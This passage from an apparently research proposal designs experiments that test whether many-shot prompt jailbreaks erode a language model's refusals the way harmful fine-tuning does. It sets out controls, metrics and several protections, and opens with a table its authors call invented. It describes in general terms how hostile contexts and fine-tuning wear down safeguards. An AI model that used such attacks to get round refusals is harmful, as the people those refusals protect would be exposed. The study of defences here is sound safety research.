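| Unprotected | 32 | 32 |
| Replay | 48 | 34 |
| Distillation | 60 | 30 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 240 | 36 |
| Context training | 40 | more than 256 |

In these invented results, tamper-resistant training protects only against fine-tuning, and context training protects mostly against prompts. This pattern would refute the strong form of the analogy, because the two columns would look similar if the two processes were the same.

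Rankings alone would be weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of five versions have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly, and about a 4% chance of matching with at most one pair of neighbours swapped. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several starting models, and preferably with several strengths of each protection.

Comparing slopes would be more informative than comparing intercepts. A model that refuses more firmly at the start should last longer against both fine-tuning and prompts, even if the two attacks work in completely different ways, so similar rises in the intercept would leave the question open. The analogy would gain real support if a protection that halves the slope in fine-tuning also halved it in prompts. Fine-tuning may not follow a power law, in which case the researchers could compare the number of examples needed to reach several levels of resistance.

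Three controls would help rule out other explanations. The first is to shuffle the examples, or move the harmful ones to the end of a mixed set, to test whether order matters equally in fine-tuning and in prompts. The second is to replace the harmful examples with harmless text of the same length, which would separate the effect of the prompt's length from the effect of its content. The third is to replace them with harmless requests and helpful answers, to test whether ordinary compliance weakens refusals.

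That last control may be the most informative, because existing results on harmless examples conflict. Alssum and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless maths problems made a model comply with two thirds of harmful requests. In Dai and Patel's experiment, harmless examples in the prompt made two of the four models less likely to comply. The two studies used very different models and amounts of data, so the conflict might disappear in a matched test. If harmless examples still weakened refusals in fine-tuning and strengthened them in prompts, no choice of learning rate could make the two effects match.

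SEAM would make a useful sixth version because harmful fine-tuning should make a SEAM model worse at everything. If reading harmful examples in a prompt acts like training on them, a long hostile context should also ruin the model's answers to ordinary questions, much more than harmless text of the same length does. If the model began to comply with harmful requests in a hostile context but still solved maths problems as well as before, that would be strong evidence that the prompt had not acted like fine-tuning.
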